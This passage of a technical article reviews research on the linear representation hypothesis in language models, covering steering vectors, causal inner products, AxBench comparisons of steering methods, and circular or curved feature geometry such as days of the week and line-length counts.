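But the matrices can't be used to predict what steering will do, because adding a steering vector creates a new input, which needs new matrices. Golden notes that the matrices are accurate only at the input they were computed for, and not even at inputs very close to it. At $z = -2$, the frozen factor of 0.88 gives $-1.76$, but the correct value is $-0.24$. Even when $z$ rises only from 2 to 2.1, the frozen factor gives an increase of 0.088, while Swish increases by 0.109.

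Some linear map always fits a single input, so the tiny error isn't evidence of linearity either. For any function $f$ and any nonzero $x$, the matrix $f(x)\,x^{\top}/\lVert x \rVert^2$ sends $x$ to exactly $f(x)$. Golden's matrices are more informative because they come from the model's own weights, but they are exact because each one fits a single input.

### Reading a concept and changing it

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that high-level concepts are encoded as directions in a model's activation space. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three meanings of this claim in use. A concept might be a line along which pairs like "king" and "queen" differ, something that a linear probe can *measure*, or something that one can change by adding a vector, an *intervention* that should not change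 other concepts.

Park and colleagues connected them at the point where the model chooses its next token. Let $\lambda$ be the final vector for a text and $\gamma(y)$ the unembedding vector for token $y$. The probability of $y$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda \cdot \gamma(y))$, so

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

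If all pairs of words that differ only in gender differ along the same direction $\bar\gamma_W$, then the log odds for each pair are a positive multiple of $\lambda \cdot \bar\gamma_W$, and $\bar\gamma_W$ works as a probe for gender.

Changing the gender of the next word may take a different vector. Adding $\bar\lambda_W$ to $\lambda$ shifts the log odds of a pair by the dot product of $\bar\lambda_W$ with the pair's difference. To raise the odds of female words without affecting, say, the choice between English and French, it must satisfy

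$$\bar\lambda_W \cdot \bar\gamma_W > 0, \qquad \bar\lambda_W \cdot \bar\gamma_Z = 0$$

for every concept $Z$ that can vary independently of gender. Let the reading vectors be $(1, 0)$ for gender and $(1, 1)$ for French. Adding $(1, 0)$ makes the next word more likely to be female but also more likely to be French. Adding $(1, -1)$ changes only the gender.

These results hold at the last layer, the only place where Hewitt agrees that the model's predictions are log-linear. Park and colleagues say they don't address the activations of intermediate layers. Their theorems therefore make the hypothesis precise but don't answer Hewitt's objection, which is about what happens between a middle layer and the last one.

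### What an angle means

Park and colleagues found that the angle between two directions, which researchers often use to compare them, is less meaningful than it looks. As with queries and keys, replacing every $\gamma$ by $A\gamma$ and every $\lambda$ by $A^{-\top}\lambda$, for any invertible matrix $A$, leaves their dot products and the model's probabilities unchanged. But it can change the angles between concepts to almost anything. For example, the reading vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ have a cosine of 0.71. If $A$ multiplies the first coordinate by 10, their cosine becomes 0.995. If $A$ subtracts the second coordinate from the first, they become $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, with a cosine of 0. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same in all three cases.

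Park and colleagues fix the angles by adding a principle: concepts that can vary independently should be at right angles. An inner product with this property, a generalized dot product, is what they call a *causal inner product*. To estimate one, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing the value of one such concept gives no information about another. Whether a word is French, for instance, reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to

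$$\langle u, w \rangle_C = u^{\top}\, \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, w,$$

where $\text{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. (The principle allows other choices too, and they picked the simplest.) The same matrix converts a reading vector into a steering vector, $\bar\lambda_W = \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$. In the example with gender and French, a matrix that makes the two concepts perpendicular is

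$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and it turns the reading vector $(1, 0)$ into the steering vector $(1, -1)$, as required.

They tested this on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts, including verb forms, capital cities and pairs of languages. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much better than the differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. When they added the vector for "female" to the final vector for "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "Queen", and then to "queen" when they added more of the vector. The algebra nearly guarantees a change in that direction. The odds of "King" against "king" stayed about the same, which is more informative because they could easily have changed.

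Under the estimated inner product, most pairs of concepts were close to perpendicular. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that almost everything comes out nearly perpendicular, even where it shouldn't. Vectors in thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular, and multiplying by the inverse covariance can add to the effect. Near-perpendicularity is therefore weak evidence that the model represents independent concepts separately. The sizable inner products between related concepts, such as different verb forms, are harder to explain this way.

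In the stream, normalization partly restores the ordinary notions of length and angle, since it rules out stretching individual coordinates. It also removes a difference in how probes and steering vectors transform. If a change of coordinates multiplies activations by a matrix $A$, it also multiplies steering vectors by $A$, but probes must be multiplied by $A^{-\top}$ to give the same readings. Yao, Li and Liu prove that if $A$ can be any invertible matrix, no rule for converting probes into steering vectors works in all coordinates. For a rotation, $A^{-\top}$ equals $A$, so rotating the stream does not change the cosine between a probe and a steering vector.

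If the model can only be rotated, the angles between its vectors are fixed, but they may not measure what people want them to. In the example, the reading vectors for gender and French remain 45 degrees apart, and the vector that changes only gender remains 45 degrees from the one that reads it. The effect of an added vector's length also depends on the length of the stream vector, because layers read a normalized copy of the stream. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 5 turns a stream vector of length 10 by 27 degrees but one of length 100 by only 3 degrees. Yao, Li and Liu note that the stream's length grows from layer to layer and that steering methods scale their vectors differently, so the same steering strength can mean quite different things in different papers.

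### How well steering works

Evidence that the middle layers represent concepts as directions has to come from experiments. Researchers have found single vectors that predict sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that intervening along such vectors reliably changes the matching behavior. But the same paper says it is almost certainly false that *all* features are such directions. Hewitt suggests a demanding standard, which is that steering should work better than prompting the model for the behavior in words.

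In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. They fitted the directions for each concept to 72 texts that expressed it, written by a language model, and 72 that didn't. They then steered the models as the models answered ordinary instructions. A judge model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. For detection, they measured how often a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, where 0.5 is chance.

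| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between the average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The directions failed by Hewitt's standard. But Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 also adds a single direction to the stream, and at one layer of the smaller model it scored 0.633, against 0.698 for prompting. A single direction can therefore steer fairly well when trained to do so, and some of the low scores reflect how the other methods choose their directions.

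The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for producing one, which would be expected if detecting a concept and changing it require different vectors. The probe's detection score of 0.940 is less impressive given that a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. Most of these concepts were apparently easy to recognize from vocabulary.

How well SAE latents perform depends heavily on how one selects them. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose and labeled latents with a supervised procedure and came close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark. Wu and colleagues had partly blamed the automatic labels for the latents' poor performance.

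Average scores also conceal cases where steering backfires. A common method, contrastive activation addition, uses the average difference between activations with and without a behavior, and on many inputs it shifts the behavior the wrong way. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) traces this to curvature. For a small steering vector $v$, the loss that measures the behavior is approximately

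$$L(v) \approx L(0) + g \cdot v + \tfrac{1}{2}\, v^{\top} H v,$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. If the loss were linear in $v$, $H$ would be zero. In practice it had "sharp" directions, along which tiny changes had large and erratic effects. Steering along these reversed the intended behavior in 53 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the condition. Removing them from a steering vector left its direction almost unchanged (a cosine above 0.974) but cut the curvature along it by a median factor of four. So the nonlinearity that worries Hewitt is real and measurable, though much of it seems to come from a small part of the vector.

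### Days of the week

A concept could also be easy to read and change without being a line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for such cases by grouping SAE latents with similar write vectors and looking at the activations each group could reconstruct. In GPT-2 they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

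No single direction can replace a circle of days. If day $k$ sits at the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right),$$

the first coordinate is 0.62 for both day 1 and day 6, and only the second coordinate tells them apart. Engels and colleagues call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could be two separate features by this test, but the two coordinates of a circle can't, since each limits the values that the other can take.

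To test whether models use the circles, the researchers asked questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the day questions and 143 of the month questions correctly. The researchers then moved the day's point to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the entire activation vector from a question about the other day. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

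This is good evidence that the plane encodes the day of the week, but it doesn't show that the model does its arithmetic by moving around the circle. GPT-2 has the circles too but got only 8 of the 49 questions about days right, and Feucht and colleagues later found that Llama-3.1-8B adds ordinary numbers and then converts the sum to a month.

Steering can also fail when concepts lie on a circle. Going from Monday at $(1, 0)$ to Tuesday at $(0.62, 0.78)$ means adding $(-0.38, 0.78)$. Adding the same vector to Thursday, at $(-0.90, 0.43)$, gives $(-1.28, 1.22)$. That point is far outside the circle, at an angle of 136 degrees. Thursday is at 154 degrees and Wednesday at 103, so the vector for "one day later" has moved Thursday back towards Wednesday. Rotating the plane by a seventh of a circle would work for every day, but that means multiplying by a matrix rather than adding a fixed vector.

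### Curves, and a computation that uses only a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a more complicated shape in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When text has a fixed line width, the model has to track the number of characters since the last line break. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions were needed to capture 95 percent of their variance. Replacing the activations in those six dimensions with the average for a different count changed where the model broke the line. A linear probe on the stream after the first layer still predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, so a probe's success doesn't show that a concept is a single direction.

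The curve lets attention pick out any count, including those in the middle of the range. If the count $c$ were stored as $c\,d$ along a direction $d$, its dot product with a query $q$ would be $c\,(d \cdot q)$, which is always largest at one end of the range. On a circle, the dot product of two points is largest when they match. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate the curve for the current count relative to a similar curve for the line width, so that the attention score is highest when a certain number of characters remain. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of that number. The model then places the characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a linear boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

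A curve in the activations doesn't mean that every computation uses it, however. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct pick the larger of two numbers. The activations for the numbers were curved here too, but the comparison relied on a single direction for each. An attention head copied the first number to the position of the second, which gave

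$$x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2),$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are nearly perpendicular directions and each $f$ rises with its number $y$. MLP neurons in layer 14 compared the two within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combined the results. Hindupur and colleagues traced the comparison to 12 neurons in all. Changing the stream in the plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$, two dimensions out of 3,584, was enough to change the answer predictably. They expect other tasks, such as adding dates, to depend more on the curved structure.

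Steering experiments also suggest that the shape of the activations matters more in some cases than in others. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) moved activations along curved paths instead of adding a fixed vector, which helped most on datasets where the activations were more strongly curved. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied how models represent the mean and spread of a distribution. Adding a fixed vector pushed the output off target, while following the curve kept it closer to the target.

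### Whether a circle refutes the hypothesis

The answer depends on which part of the hypothesis one means. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for July 2024, Chris Olah wrote that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they are linear in the mathematical sense. Mathematical linearity means that features combine by addition and that a feature's representation scales up as the feature becomes more intense. Circular features contradict only the claim about dimension. Olah considers linearity the more important property, because without it researchers would have to rethink basic questions such as how to interpret a model's weights.

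The circles that Engels and colleagues found seem to fit both conditions. They propose replacing the usual sum of directions with

$$x = \sum_i V_i f_i,$$

where each $f_i$ is a short vector, such as a point on a circle, and $V_i$ places it in its own small subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. The distance from the center often reflected how strongly the feature was present, so the full shape was closer to a cone than to a circle, much as Olah's condition on intensity requires. Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in this broader sense.

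Most of the evidence from probes still holds if the model represents the days of the week as a circle rather than as separate lines. "Tuesday" is then a direction from the center of the circle, and a probe can find it. But the probe can't show whether that direction is a separate feature or one point on a continuous curve. In Mistral 7B, "very late on Monday" lay between Monday and Tuesday, which favors a continuous curve.

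A weakness of the broader hypothesis is that it is easier to satisfy. Any seven points fit in six dimensions, so finding the days of the week in a subspace is informative only because the subspace has two dimensions, holds the days in the right order, and affects the model's answers. A counterexample would have to break the rules for adding or scaling. Róbert Csordás and colleagues reported one in 2024 for small recurrent networks, which stored the tokens of a sequence at different orders of magnitude instead of in different directions. Making a token's vector larger in this code changes its position in the sequence, and no choice of subspaces separates one position from another.
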